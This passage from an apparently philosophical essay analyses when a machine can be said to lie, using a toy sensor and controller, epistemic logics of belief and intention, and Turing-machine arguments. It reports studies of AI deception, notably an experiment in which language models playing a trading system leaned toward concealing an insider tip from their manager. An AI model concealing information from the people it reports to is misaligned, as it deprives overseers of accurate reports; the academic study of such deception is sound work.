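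The intervention must also change nothing else that affects the machine's decision. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make it. A more likely explanation is that the extra sentence drew GPT-4's attention to what the text was about.

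### Changing an estimate or pulling a lever

So far the test shows only that S sends HOT to get the valve opened. When R can no longer receive signals, HOT stops changing what R stores about the tank and also stops opening the valve, so S would stop sending it even if it had only ever worked as a switch. The traditional intention condition requires more, because a liar must aim to influence what the addressee believes.

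Two versions of R can separate these effects. In the first, HOT makes R store "tank hot" nine times in ten, and R opens the valve whenever it stores that value. In the second, HOT opens the valve directly nine times in ten, and R also writes "tank hot" in a log that controls nothing. Suppose the engineer now writes "tank hot" into R's memory nine times in ten, whatever S does. With the first version, silence becomes worth 0.9 to S while HOT is still worth 0.8, so S stops sending HOT. With the second, silence is still worth nothing, so S keeps sending it.

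Under Ward and colleagues' definition, S intended the first controller to store "tank hot" as a means of opening the valve. The entry in the second controller's log was a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car. Their full definition lets an agent intend several outcomes together, but it excludes any outcome that the agent's reasons for acting don't require.

The behavioural test still has a problem. A sensor that remembers only how its last ten messages turned out would behave the same if someone replaced one controller with the other overnight. Nothing in it represents what R stores, yet the test implies that the sensor intended to change the first controller's estimate.

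Ward and colleagues' other version of the definition avoids this by relying on the agent's own picture of the world. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle this way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, to intend that R believe the tank is hot, S would need an internal model in which HOT changes R's estimate and the estimate opens the valve.

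An engineer could look for such a model by giving S new information about R's estimate. Suppose R gets its own thermometer and announces that the tank is cold. A sensor that tracks R's estimate should stop sending HOT immediately, since the message will no longer change that estimate. A sensor that tracks only the valve will send up to ten more messages before it stops. The announcement has to be new to S, because S could otherwise have learned in training that the valve stays shut after one.

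Shkolnikov ran an experiment of this kind on two language models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played Alpha, a trading system that had traded on a secret tip about a merger. Each model then had to answer whether Alpha had received non-public information before the announcement. In some versions Alpha's manager, Amy, already knew about the tip, and in others she knew only what was in Alpha's report. Shkolnikov measured which answer each model favoured before it produced one, because models choose words partly at random and may not give the answer they favour.

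When no money was at stake, both models leaned further towards concealing the tip if Amy had not heard about it than if she had, Gemma by 33 percentage points and Qwen by 13. So whether Amy could still be misled about the tip affected what the models preferred to say. The effect was much larger for positively framed questions (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than for negatively framed ones (8 points and 1 point).

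The models responded less clearly to goals. Shkolnikov told them that Alpha's objective was to maximise returns, and varied whether concealment kept or lost the profits. If the models were pursuing that objective, stating it should have made them conceal less when concealment lost the profits. But on positively framed questions, stating it raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment kept the profits and by 3 points when it lost them. Qwen's preference rose by 9 and 4 points. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did not represent the payoffs reliably enough.

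Shkolnikov also examined where the strategy came from. He gave the models a motive for concealment, and in some versions also told them to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. This instruction raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen compared with the motive alone. Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows a deceptive objective to be a model's own. That matters more for blame than for lying, since an employee who lies on orders still lies, even though he didn't invent the objective. The models' failure to follow the stated objective is a stronger reason to doubt that they concealed the tip for a purpose.

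### What people call a robot's lie

Ordinary speakers seem to have little trouble with the intention condition. Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States for a preregistered online experiment and analysed the answers of 333 after exclusions. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist, who thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, but tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. For some participants Ken was an experienced employee, and for others an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. In half the versions the manager was in her office, and in the other half she had just gone out, so Ken's statement was accidentally true.

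| Ken's statement | Said the human lied | Said the robot lied |
|---|---|---|
| False | 92% | 92% |
| Accidentally true | 75% | 64% |

In all four versions, about 80 per cent or more said that Ken intended to deceive the guest. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human, and blamed both more when the statement was false. The gap between 75 and 64 per cent was narrowly statistically significant in one test, but the difference between human and robot was not significant in the overall analysis.

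Most participants did not require a lie to be false, even when a robot told it, which supports leaving falsity out of a definition of machine lying. They also called the robot's statement a lie as readily as the human's, so applying the word to machines does not appear to stretch its ordinary meaning.

The results only partly support the intention condition. When the human's statement was false, 92 per cent of participants said that he lied but only 83 per cent said that he intended to deceive, so at least 9 per cent must have called it a lie without seeing that intention. The story also resembles the servant's "Madam is not at home", but most participants evidently did not take Ken to be speaking in a polite code.

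The experiment cannot show that a robot has the states that lying requires, because the story supplies them. Participants read what Ken "knows" and "thinks", and that the robot makes its own decisions. They did not have to judge from a rule table or a series of messages whether a machine believed or wanted anything. Kneer replies that strict philosophical accounts of intention matter little in practice, since people's everyday psychology determines how they treat robots. That is a good reason to expect people to blame a robot like Ken, but it does not help an engineer determine whether S would stop sending HOT to a deaf controller.

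Kneer called for replications with other scenarios and with robots that look different. Later research by Rosero, Dula and colleagues, in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, instead studied how people judge robots that deceive. Brewer Gillham (2024) reports in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* that participants accepted a robot's lie about the outside world that spared someone pain, but not a robot's lie about its own capabilities. People can approve of a statement and still call it a lie, so these findings neither confirm nor contradict Kneer's.

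## A definition in the logic of belief, intention and communication

The people in Kneer's experiment could rely on common sense about believing and intending, but a formal definition has to specify how these attitudes relate to telling someone something. Sakama and colleagues do this in a logic called BIC (belief, intention and communication). Its agents include robots and computer programs, so S and R count as agents.

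### Three operators and a set of worlds

BIC begins with plain sentences such as "the tank is hot" and combines them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ⊃ (if … then). It adds three operators, for any agents *a* and *b* and any sentence σ:

- B_a σ means that *a* believes σ.
- I_a σ means that *a* intends σ to be true.
- C_ab σ means that *a* communicates σ to *b*.

One operator can apply to another, so I_S B_R hot means that S intends R to believe that the tank is hot.

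Logicians explain such operators with possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things could be, including the tank's temperature and what S and R believe about it. Arrows link the worlds, and S's belief arrows lead from each world to the worlds that fit what S believes there. S believes that the tank is hot if it is hot in every world those arrows reach. If the tank is hot in some of those worlds and cold in others, S has no view. Intention and communication work the same way, with their own arrows.

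The axioms fall into four groups:

- **Belief.** An agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs and never believes a contradiction. It also believes that it has the beliefs it has, and that it lacks the ones it lacks.
- **Intention and communication.** An agent intends whatever follows from what it intends, and communicates whatever follows from what it communicates. It never intends or communicates a contradiction.
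- **Links between the operators.** An agent is always right about what it intends and communicates, which bears on whether a machine can lie without knowing it. Whatever it communicates, it intends to communicate. Whatever it does not communicate, it intends not to communicate.
- **Theorems.** Every agent believes, intends and communicates every theorem of the logic.

The rule about theorems comes from the use of arrows, because a sentence that is true in every world is true in every world an arrow leads to. The rule looks absurd, since nobody normally communicates that the tank is either hot or not hot.

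The links between the operators are more troublesome when BIC is applied to machines. When the technician crossed two wires, S sent HOT although its record said COLD. If that counts as communication, BIC implies that S intended to communicate that the tank was hot and believes that it communicated this, but neither seems true. BIC can represent this kind of slip only as a case in which S communicated nothing.

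### Lies and their neighbours

Sakama and colleagues define several kinds of dishonest message with these operators.

| Name | Definition |
|---|---|
| Lie about truth | C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ |
| Lie about truthfulness | C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b B_a σ |
| Lie with an objective φ | C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_a B_b φ ∧ B_a B_b (σ ⊃ φ) |
| Bullshit | C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ |

In a lie about truth, which is the traditional lie, an agent communicates σ to someone, believes that σ is false, and intends the recipient to believe σ.

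In a lie about truthfulness, the liar wants the hearer to believe that the liar believes σ, as when the crime boss lies to the suspected informant. A machine could do the same. Suppose R has its own thermometer, so S cannot change R's view of the tank. S sends HOT anyway, so that R will conclude that S's probe is faulty and call a technician. S intends R to believe that S believes the tank is hot, but does not intend R to believe that the tank is hot.

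In a lie with an objective, the liar intends the hearer to believe something further, φ, does not think that the hearer believes it yet, and thinks that the hearer takes φ to follow from σ. For example, a salesperson says that a product is of high quality, though he believes it is not, because he expects the customer to buy anything of high quality. The liar need not care whether the hearer believes σ itself. A woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove wants him to believe only that she can't talk. S's objective might be for R to believe that the valve ought to be open. Once S thinks that R believes this, further HOT messages are no longer lies with that objective, though they may still be lies about truth.

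Bullshit is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without concern for how things are. In BIC it is a message about which the sender has no belief either way, such as a recommendation to buy stocks from a consultant who has no idea whether they are a good investment. If the sender also intends the hearer to believe the message, it is intentional bullshit. BIC's definition captures a lack of belief better than a lack of concern. A sensor that always sends HOT, whatever temperature it has recorded, fits Frankfurt's description, but BIC classifies it as sincere on hot days and untruthful on cold ones.

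BIC also covers misleading someone without making an untruthful statement. An agent withholds information if it believes σ, does not communicate it, and intends the other agent not to believe it. The evolved robots that stayed dark beside the food would be withholding information if they had intentions. A half-truth is a statement the speaker believes, made so that the hearer will draw a conclusion the speaker thinks is false. In Sakama and colleagues' example, John tells Mary that he has a permanent job, hoping she will infer that his income is stable, and does not mention that his employer is nearly bankrupt.

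Machines often send several values at once. If S reports a false temperature and a true pressure, and intends R to believe both, the combined report is a lie because S believes the combination is false. This does not mean that S lied about the pressure.

Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, compared formal definitions with the conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An earlier definition by Caminada, C_a σ ∧ B_a ¬σ, fails because it mentions neither a hearer nor an intention. One by B. O'Neill fails because it requires the speaker to intend only that the hearer think him sincere. Heidenreich found that the first definition to meet every condition was the lie about truth, which Sakama and colleagues published in 2010. That result depends largely on the choice of standard, because anyone who counts the frightened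 witness as a liar will think the intention clause is a fault.

Recent work on AI often leaves the clause out. *Did you lie?* (2026) instructs a language model judge that a lie is a statement the assistant believes to be false when making it, even if the statement is true. *Telling FIBS* (2026) looks for "knowing falsehoods", which require only that the model believe at least one of its statements is false.

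Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, built a definition without the clause into a working program. The program compares what a speaker asserts with a stored list of the speaker's beliefs, and uses a mismatch as a substitute for the intention. It classifies Ibbieta's answer about the cemetery as an "erroneous lie", meaning one that is dishonest but true. The list gives every relevant fact a truth value, so the program cannot represent a speaker who has no belief about a fact, such as S when it guesses. In a separate step, Icard and colleagues assess whether a lie is wrong by applying several moral theories to Ibbieta's choices, with different results. A strict Kantian rule forbids even the lie that saves his comrade, while a rule based on actual outcomes permits that lie and forbids the one that gets the comrade killed.

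### Sincere, lying or bullshitting

Suppose that *a* communicates σ to *b* and intends *b* to believe it. Sakama and colleagues prove that *a* must then be communicating sincerely, lying about truth, or bullshitting intentionally. The proof looks only at what *a* believes:

1. Either *a* believes σ or it does not. If it does, the communication is sincere.
2. If *a* does not believe σ, either it believes ¬σ or it does not. If it does, all three clauses of a lie about truth hold.
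3. If *a* believes neither σ nor ¬σ, the message is intentional bullshit.

Conversely, each of these descriptions includes C_ab σ and I_a B_b σ. No two of the descriptions can hold at once, because an agent in BIC never believes both σ and ¬σ.

This result is useful to an engineer who already knows that S sent HOT and meant R to believe it. The engineer can then tell whether S lied by checking whether S's record is HOT, COLD or empty. The result does not cover messages sent without that intention, such as those of the frightened witness and the consultant who only wants his fee. It also treats belief as all or nothing, so if S stores a 30 per cent chance that the tank is hot, someone must choose a threshold before the proof applies.

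### A lie in four worlds

Four worlds are enough to model S lying to R. The tank is either cold or hot, and R either has no view or believes that it is hot. World 1 is the actual world.

| World | Tank | R's view | S's belief arrows lead to | R's belief arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | cold | none | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | hot | none | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 | cold | believes hot | 3 | 4 |
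| 4 | hot | believes hot | 4 | 4 |

From every world, the arrows for S's message to R lead to worlds 2 and 4, where the tank is hot. The arrows for S's intentions lead to worlds 3 and 4, where R believes that it is hot. All other arrows, including those for R's intentions and messages, run from every world to every world, so they rule out no worlds. These arrows satisfy all the axioms.

Each clause of a lie about truth holds in world 1:

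- **C_SR hot.** The message arrows lead to worlds 2 and 4, and the tank is hot in both.
- **B_S ¬hot.** S's only belief arrow leads back to world 1, where the tank is cold.
- **I_S B_R hot.** The intention arrows lead to worlds 3 and 4. From both of these, R's belief arrow leads to world 4, where the tank is hot.

S is therefore lying, although R has not yet formed a view. S is also lying in world 3, where R believes that the tank is hot. Sakama and colleagues use "deception" only when the lie causes the belief. In worlds 2 and 4, S sends the same message with the same intention but is sincere, because it believes that the tank is hot.

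Small changes to the model produce other cases. For the broken sensor, S's belief arrows from world 1 lead to world 2, and those from world 3 lead to world 4. In all four worlds, S then believes that the tank is hot, so the untruthfulness clause fails. If S's belief arrows from worlds 1 and 2 instead lead to both of those worlds, and likewise for worlds 3 and 4, S has no view on whether the tank is hot, and its message is bullshit. The bullshit is intentional if S's intention arrows are unchanged, but a sensor that picks its message at random would have different intention arrows.

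The model also shows a weakness in how BIC treats intention. In BIC, an agent intends whatever holds in every one of its intended worlds. Suppose R writes "tank hot" in a log whenever it believes the tank is hot. Worlds 3 and 4 then both contain the log entry, so S intends the entry as well, even if it has no use for it. Ward and colleagues' definition was designed to exclude side effects like this.

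### How the message changes R

BIC describes a single moment. It can express that S is lying to R, but not how R's beliefs change when HOT arrives. Dynamic logics describe that change by treating a lie as an action that turns one model into another.

van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, distinguishes three such actions by what the speaker believes beforehand. A speaker who announces σ is truthful if she believes σ, lying if she believes ¬σ, and bluffing if she is uncertain. He deliberately leaves intention out.

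All three announcements change the model in the same way. The speaker's arrows stay as they are, and the hearer drops every arrow to a world in which the speaker does not believe σ. In world 1, R's belief arrows lead to worlds 1 and 2. When S announces that the tank is hot, R drops the arrow to world 1, because in that world S believes that the tank is cold. Only the arrow to world 2 remains, so R now believes that the tank is hot and that S believes so too, while S still believes that it is cold.

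This works badly if R already believed that the tank was cold. R's only arrow from world 1 would lead back to world 1, and the announcement would remove it. With no arrows left, R would believe every sentence, since no reachable world makes any of them false. Van Ditmarsch describes two kinds of hearer that avoid this. A sceptical hearer ignores an announcement that contradicts what it already believes, and may conclude that the speaker is mistaken. A revising hearer gives up the old belief instead. His example of extreme credulity comes from the film *The Invention of Lying*, in which a man with $300 in his account tells a bank clerk that he has $800. Her screen shows $300, but she assumes that the computer is wrong and pays him.

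*The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency* (2026) instead models announcements, including lies, in logics where a contradiction does not imply every statement. Such logics may suit a controller that has to keep working while storing conflicting readings from several sensors.

A designer can make R credulous, sceptical or revising, and the choice affects what S could be trying to do. A sensor that tracked R's beliefs would have no reason to send HOT to a sceptical controller that already believed the tank was cold.

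### Lies that come true

Dynamic logic also shows how a lie can become true because someone believes it. In a puzzle that van Ditmarsch analyses, Anne and Bill each receive a whole number, zero or above, and both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number, from which Bill learns only that she does not have 0. Bill then lies and says that he knows hers. Anne reasons that he could know it only if he had 1, so she announces, wrongly but sincerely, that she knows his number. If Anne had 4, she could not have worked out a number for Bill from his claim. Bill can therefore infer that she has 2, and his claim to know her number is now true.

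*True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) studies, in general, false statements that become true when announced. In its notation, [φ]φ means "after the announcement of φ, φ is true", and φ is a true lie if ¬φ → [φ]φ always holds. The logic has no speaker, so an announcement counts as a lie if it is false. After an announcement of φ, hearers no longer consider possible any world where φ was false.

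One true lie is "the tank is hot or R believes that it is". Suppose the tank is cold and R has no view, as in world 1. The statement is false in world 1 but true in world 2, so after the announcement R keeps only the arrow to world 2 and believes that the tank is hot. This makes the second half of the statement true, although the tank is still cold. "R believes that the tank is hot" is also a true lie, but a less interesting one, because if R did not believe it beforehand, the announcement removes all R's arrows and leaves R believing everything, including that the tank is hot.

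A lie can also change the facts by changing what people do. In a story that Ågotnes and colleagues adapt from a Chinese folktale, Mei wants two shy friends to come to her party. Each will come only if the other does, and neither plans to. She privately tells each of them that the other is coming. Both change their minds and come, which makes her statements true. A trading program could do the same by falsely reporting that others were selling and so causing a sell-off.

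Mei's statements were lies because she believed them false when she made them, even though an auditor who compared them with the guest list would find nothing wrong. A definition for machines therefore has to refer to the sender's record at the moment of sending, since S may overwrite that record a second later.

### What the logic leaves out

The axioms for belief make every agent a perfect reasoner. Under BIC, a program that stores the rules of sudoku and the starting digits of a puzzle already believes the entire solution. If it prints a wrong digit before it has worked anything out, its message contradicts its beliefs. The program has then lied under BIC if it meant someone to believe the digit, even though it was guessing. Sakama and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which affects most logics of belief based on possible worlds. A definition based on stored values avoids the problem,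 because the program has stored no value for that square.

BIC also doesn't help us decide which beliefs a physical machine has. The arrows in the four-world model came from the description of the case, and an engineer who opened up S would need some other theory to draw them. Beliefs are fairly easy to identify in agents whose designers write them into the program. In 2019, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues proposed a way to build agents that model another agent's mind in order to deceive it, using a programming language made for such agents.

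Behaviour may help show what other machines believe. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a definition on which an agent believes a sentence if it acts as though it had observed the sentence to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the sentence to be false. S believes "the tank is cold" under this definition, since it would have taken readings more often if the probe had shown a hot tank.

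Beliefs are harder to identify in language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers struggle to tell whether a change of context has altered a model's beliefs or led it to play a role. *Telling FIBS* accepts any one of several signs of belief. One is that the model has learned to predict training text that it could predict well only by absorbing the statement. This is stronger evidence of what the model learned than of what guides a particular answer.

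### A definition for machines

The following definition is a synthesis of the conditions discussed so far, and none of the works cited gives it in this form. S lies to R with message *m* if, when S sends *m*:

1. *m* means σ under the protocol that S and R share;
2. S's record says not-σ; and
3. S sends *m* because doing so tends to make R's record say σ.

The clauses correspond to C_SR σ, B_S ¬σ and I_S B_R σ, but they refer to things an engineer can look for in a protocol, a memory and a pattern of behaviour.

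The protocol in clause 1 can be written by designers, or it can be a code that arose where the interests of sender and receiver coincided. The message can be the absence of a signal. Van Ditmarsch notes that someone can lie by doing nothing if everyone knows what doing nothing means. If S and R share a rule that a minute's silence means the tank is cold, S can lie by staying silent for a minute while the value in its record is HOT.

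Whether a stored value is one of the records in clauses 2 and 3 depends on its role, not its label. If HOT only closes a circuit in R, S cannot use it to lie to R.

The most important word in clause 3 is "because", which means that the effect on R's record currently controls what S sends. An engineer can test this by stopping R from receiving messages or by writing σ into R's record in advance. "Tends" allows for failure, so a message that usually persuades R can still be a lie when R ignores it.

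*AI Deception* (2025) also considers the effect on the receiver, but it counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the sender's favour. It uses this definition to avoid attributing intention to the sender. Like other definitions based on outward behaviour, it does not separate lies from honest mistakes, though this is not a drawback for someone who only wants to protect R. If S earned a reward whenever R opened the valve, its false alarms from a broken probe would count as deceptive.

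### The nine cases again

The table applies three definitions to the nine cases. The version without an intention condition keeps only clauses 1 and 2. For Castro, the table repeats the verdicts of the repaired test, with linked states and an honest checking machine.

| Case | Assembled definition | Without clause 3 | Castro, repaired | Reason for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Honest report | no lie | no lie | no lie | |
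| 2. Broken sensor | no lie | no lie | no lie | |
| 3. Opposite code | no lie | lie, if the ordinary code is the shared one | lie | S uses HOT to report a cold tank, so it is not trying to make R store "hot". |
| 4. Programmer's rule | no lie by S | lie | lie | S would send HOT whatever that did to R's record. The programmer may be lying through S. |
| 5. Learned rule | lie, if S responds to what R stores | lie | lie | Training can leave S with a fixed habit or with a way of tracking R. |
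| 6. Guess | no lie | no lie | lie | S has no record to contradict. The checking machine has no rule for a blank record. |
| 7. Relay | no lie by S | no lie by S | no lie | |
| 8. Ignored report | no lie | lie, if HOT still tells R something | lie | HOT cannot change R's record. |
| 9. Accidental truth | lie, if S misreports to change R's record | lie | lie | The case does not specify why S misreports. |

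Under the assembled definition, S does not lie when it follows the programmer's rule, though someone else may have lied. Most people will resist this verdict, because S stores COLD, acts on COLD and sends HOT. But a false "Beware of the dog" sign goes on misleading visitors after its owner has forgotten about it, and nobody thinks the sign is lying. Unlike the sign, S has a record of its own, so it meets clause 2, but nothing about R affects what S sends.

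One could also read "because" historically, so that S meets clause 3 if HOT is in its table because it once misled R. S would then be lying under any learned rule that training had favoured for misleading R, even if S could no longer adapt. But the historical reading, unlike the present-tense one, would also make S the liar under the programmer's rule, and whether S lied would depend on the programmer's motives, as it does in Morris's account.

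The drawback of clause 3 is that a company could train a sensor to send false alarms and then freeze it, and the sensor would mislead R every day without lying. The company may still have lied if it knew what the sensor would do. If it did not know, there was no liar, and the version without clause 3 is better for finding the false alarms. But freezing a machine does not always have this result. The language models in Shkolnikov's experiment were not learning during the test, yet they still responded to what the manager knew.

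Clause 3 also excludes bald-faced lies. Suppose R stores the temperature from its own thermometer, but its safety rules require it to open the valve whenever S sends HOT. S knows that R's record will stay COLD, but sends HOT to get the valve opened. This resembles the student's denial to the dean. Under the assembled definition, S has not lied, because it is not trying to change R's record. Anyone who thinks the student lied needs a weaker clause 3, that S sends *m* because of what this makes R do. The ignored report would still not be a lie, because R does nothing in response, and neither would the signal from the crossed wires, because S does not send it for any effect.

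## Whether a machine can know that it is lying

The assembled definition requires S's record to contradict its message, but S does not have to register the contradiction. Castro would consider this a serious omission. He argues that a liar always knows he is lying and that a Turing machine cannot know this, so computers cannot lie.

### Castro's self-test

Castro begins with self-deception, in which a person tries to lie to himself about something he doesn't want to acknowledge. He quotes David Shapiro, who describes such people as speaking louder than usual and looking past the listener, as if practising a speech. Castro thinks this behaviour shows a kind of self-monitoring that occurs in every lie, whether to oneself or to others, in which the liar keeps reminding himself that he is not telling the truth.

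A machine that monitored itself in this way would have to acknowledge both what is true and what is not. Castro takes this to mean that the machine must apply his two-machine test to itself, acting as both the suspected liar and the checking machine. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The machine reads a symbol, enters a new state and writes a symbol.
2. It searches its own table for a writing rule that explains what it wrote. It finds the rule it has just used, and infers its state from that rule.
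3. It moves, and searches its table for a movement rule that explains the move. It again finds the rule it has just used, which gives the same state.
4. The two inferred states match, so the verdict is not "lie".

For any machine, even if several states fit the written symbol or the move, the state the machine actually entered is always among them, so the two sets of candidate states always share a member. Linking the states doesn't change this, because a machine's actual states follow one another by its own next-state rules. Castro concludes that a Turing machine "cannot possibly output that it is, itself, lying", and that awareness of lying and self-deception both seem to be non-computable.

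Castro also concludes that an agent is accountable for a lie only if it knows that it is lying. A robot that imitates human behaviour well is therefore not a moral agent unless it is also self-aware. He worries that only the self-aware being itself can recognise its self-awareness, in which case people might fail to treat a sentient robot as a moral agent.

The result that the two states match is valid, but it has little to do with lying. The honest copying machine passes its self-test, and so does the altered one that stores C and reports H, because every machine follows its own table. Castro also assumes that the checking machine is truthful, so a machine that checks itself is assumed to be truthful before the test begins.

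A more useful self-test would give the machine another table for comparison. A Turing machine can store a second machine's table on its tape and follow it as data, as a universal Turing machine does. If the altered copying machine has the honest table on its tape, a log of its own three steps, and extra rules for running the linked test, it will reach the verdict "lie", just as a separate checking machine would. A machine can therefore use Castro's procedure to conclude that it has lied, as long as it doesn't use its own table as the standard.

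### Knowing that one lies and lying to oneself

Castro moves from self-deception to the knowledge that one is lying, on the grounds that both involve self-monitoring. The two are very different in BIC, where Sakama and colleagues prove that every liar believes it is lying (Proposition 3.9) and that an agent with sensible intentions cannot lie to itself (Proposition 3.10).

The first proof takes the three clauses of a lie about truth one at a time. Suppose *a* lies to *b* that σ. By the axioms of BIC:

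- C_ab σ implies B_a C_ab σ, so *a* believes that it is communicating σ.
- B_a ¬σ implies B_a B_a ¬σ, so *a* believes that it believes σ is false.
- I_a B_b σ implies B_a I_a B_b σ, so *a* believes that it intends *b* to believe σ.

An agent that believes three things separately also believes them together, so *a* believes that it is lying. The same argument works for lies about truthfulness.

This result depends entirely on axioms that make every agent introspective. Every lying program in BIC therefore knows that it is lying, but the proof is not evidence that a real program would know. Sakama and colleagues prove in much the same way that sincere speakers believe they are sincere and that bullshitters believe they are bullshitting.

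A real machine could easily lack that knowledge. Suppose one part of S keeps the record, and another part chooses messages for their effect on R without reading the record. When the record is COLD and S sends HOT, all three clauses of the assembled definition hold, but nothing in S detects the conflict. This looks more like indifference to the truth than like lying, which gives some support to Castro's view that a liar must know that it is lying. Anyone who agrees with him can add a fourth clause requiring S to store the fact that its message contradicts its record.

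For the second result, Sakama and colleagues introduce "rational balance". An agent is rationally balanced on a sentence if, when it believes the sentence, it doesn't intend to stop believing it. In symbols, B_a σ ⊃ ¬I_a ¬B_a σ. Suppose that *a* lies to itself that σ and is rationally balanced on ¬σ:

1. Because *a* is lying, it believes ¬σ and intends itself to believe σ.
2. Believing σ rules out believing ¬σ, and an agent intends whatever follows from what it intends. So *a* intends not to believe ¬σ.
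3. But *a* does believe ¬σ, so by rational balance it does not intend to stop believing it. This contradicts step 2.

Rational balance is an extra assumption, not an axiom, and an agent without it can lie to itself. Two worlds are enough to model such an agent, S. The tank is cold in the first world and hot in the second. S's belief arrows lead from each world back to the same world, while its intention arrows and the arrows for its messages to itself all lead to the second world. In the first world, S therefore believes the tank is cold, tells itself that the tank is hot, and intends to believe that it is hot. By Proposition 3.9, S also believes that it is lying to itself.

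Both propositions concern a single moment. A machine can more easily mislead its later self. It can write a false value in a log, overwrite its record of the true value, and later rely on the log. People do something similar when they set a watch five minutes fast.

In Castro's self-test, the same machine is both liar and checker, so any lie the test found would be a lie to itself. His result is therefore closer to Proposition 3.10 than to a denial of Proposition 3.9. Even if no machine could lie to itself, a machine might still know that it was lying to another, as every rationally balanced liar does in BIC.

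### A machine that marks its own false report

A small machine can detect that its report contradicts its record. Neither this counterexample nor the criticism it supports comes from a published reply to Castro.

The machine works out whether 6 is even. Its tape begins with six 1s, followed by blanks. The machine writes its record in the first square after the 1s and its report in the second, using E for even and O for odd. The third square after the 1s is private, and a receiving machine reads only the report.

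| State | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 1 | 1 | right | odd |
| odd | 1 | 1 | right | even |
| even | blank | E | right | stored |
| stored | blank | O | left | sent |
| sent | E | E | right | saw-E |
| saw-E | O | O | right | differ |
| saw-E | E | E | right | agree |
| differ | blank | X | right | stop |

These rows are enough for even numbers, and similar rows would deal with odd ones. The machine starts in the state *even* and takes eleven steps:

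1. In steps 1 to 6, it passes over the 1s, alternating between *odd* and *even*. After the sixth 1 it is in *even*.
2. In step 7, it reads a blank and writes E as its record.
3. In step 8, it writes O as its report and moves back to the record.
4. In step 9, it reads E in the record and moves right.
5. In step 10, it reads O in the report and goes into the state *differ*.
6. In step 11, it writes X in the private square. It has no rule for *stop*, so it halts.

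The tape now holds six 1s followed by E, O and X. If the fourth row made the machine write E, it would find E in both squares, go into *agree* and halt without writing X. Whether the machine writes X therefore depends on how the two squares compare.

This machine passes Castro's self-test. It makes the false report in step 8, when it reads a blank, writes O and moves left. Writing O on a blank and moving left after an O can each be explained only by the state *sent*, so the two inferred states match. They also match in the other ten steps. Castro would conclude that the machine cannot output that it is lying, but it has just written a mark that it writes only when its report contradicts its record. The self-test missed the false report, so its result is not evidence that the mark is uncomputable.

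Giving X a role in what the machine does answers the objection that X is only a symbol, and that calling it knowledge is like relying on the label of a memory cell. Suppose the receiving machine queries the sender again about whether 6 is even. If the sender's private square holds X, the sender repeats its earlier report. If the square is blank, it sends its record. X then guides what the sender does by serving as a record that the earlier report was false, much like the reminder that Castro thinks every liar gives himself.

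Another objection is that, under the assembled definition, this machine doesn't lie, because it writes O regardless of the effect on the receiver, like a sensor that follows the programmer's rule. A more complicated machine avoids this problem. Suppose S sends HOT only when it predicts that the message will change R's record. S then has both facts it needs, that the message contradicts its own record and that it chose the message for its effect on R. With one more comparison, it can write X only when both are true.

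The mark has to stay private for the lie to work. If the machine sent "6 is odd, and I do not believe it", the hearer would learn from the second half that the machine does not believe the first. Sakama and colleagues prove that no agent can sincerely communicate a sentence of this form, and that no agent can use one to lie about truthfulness. The liar would have to intend the hearer to believe that the liar both does and does not believe the first half.

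### What a machine can know about itself

Logicians have proved that a machine can know a good deal, though there are limits to what it can know about itself. One might expect those limits to support Castro.

A machine can use a complete description of its own program. This follows from the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* presents it in terms of a numbered list of all programs. Let *f* be any computable procedure that turns each program number into another. By the theorem, some program *n* behaves exactly like program *f*(*n*). The proof constructs *n* in three steps:

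1. Let *b*(*x*) be the number of a program that first runs program *x* on the input *x*, and then behaves like the program whose number comes out.
2. Let *k* be the number of a program that computes *f*(*b*(*x*)) from *x*.
3. Let *n* be *b*(*k*). Program *n* first runs program *k* on the input *k*, which gives *f*(*b*(*k*)), or *f*(*n*). It then behaves like program *f*(*n*).

The recursion theorem lets programmers include "get my own code" as a step in any program. In an example from University of Toronto lecture notes, a machine computes the factorial of *x* by getting its own code, running it on *x* − 1 and multiplying the result by *x*. The theorem also guarantees that a machine can search its own table, as Castro's self-test requires.

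The best-known limit, proved by William Reinhardt, is that an idealised machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. The machine lists every sentence it knows, in the language of arithmetic with an added symbol K for "I know that". It knows basic logic and arithmetic, draws every conclusion that follows from what it knows, and knows nothing false. Knowing its code means knowing, for a particular number *e*, that the sentences it knows are exactly those listed by program *e*. Knowing its truthfulness means knowing, for each sentence φ, that if it knows φ then φ is true.

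Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short proof. Suppose a machine knows both:

1. By a standard construction of Gödel's, there is a sentence φ that is true exactly when program *e* does not list φ.
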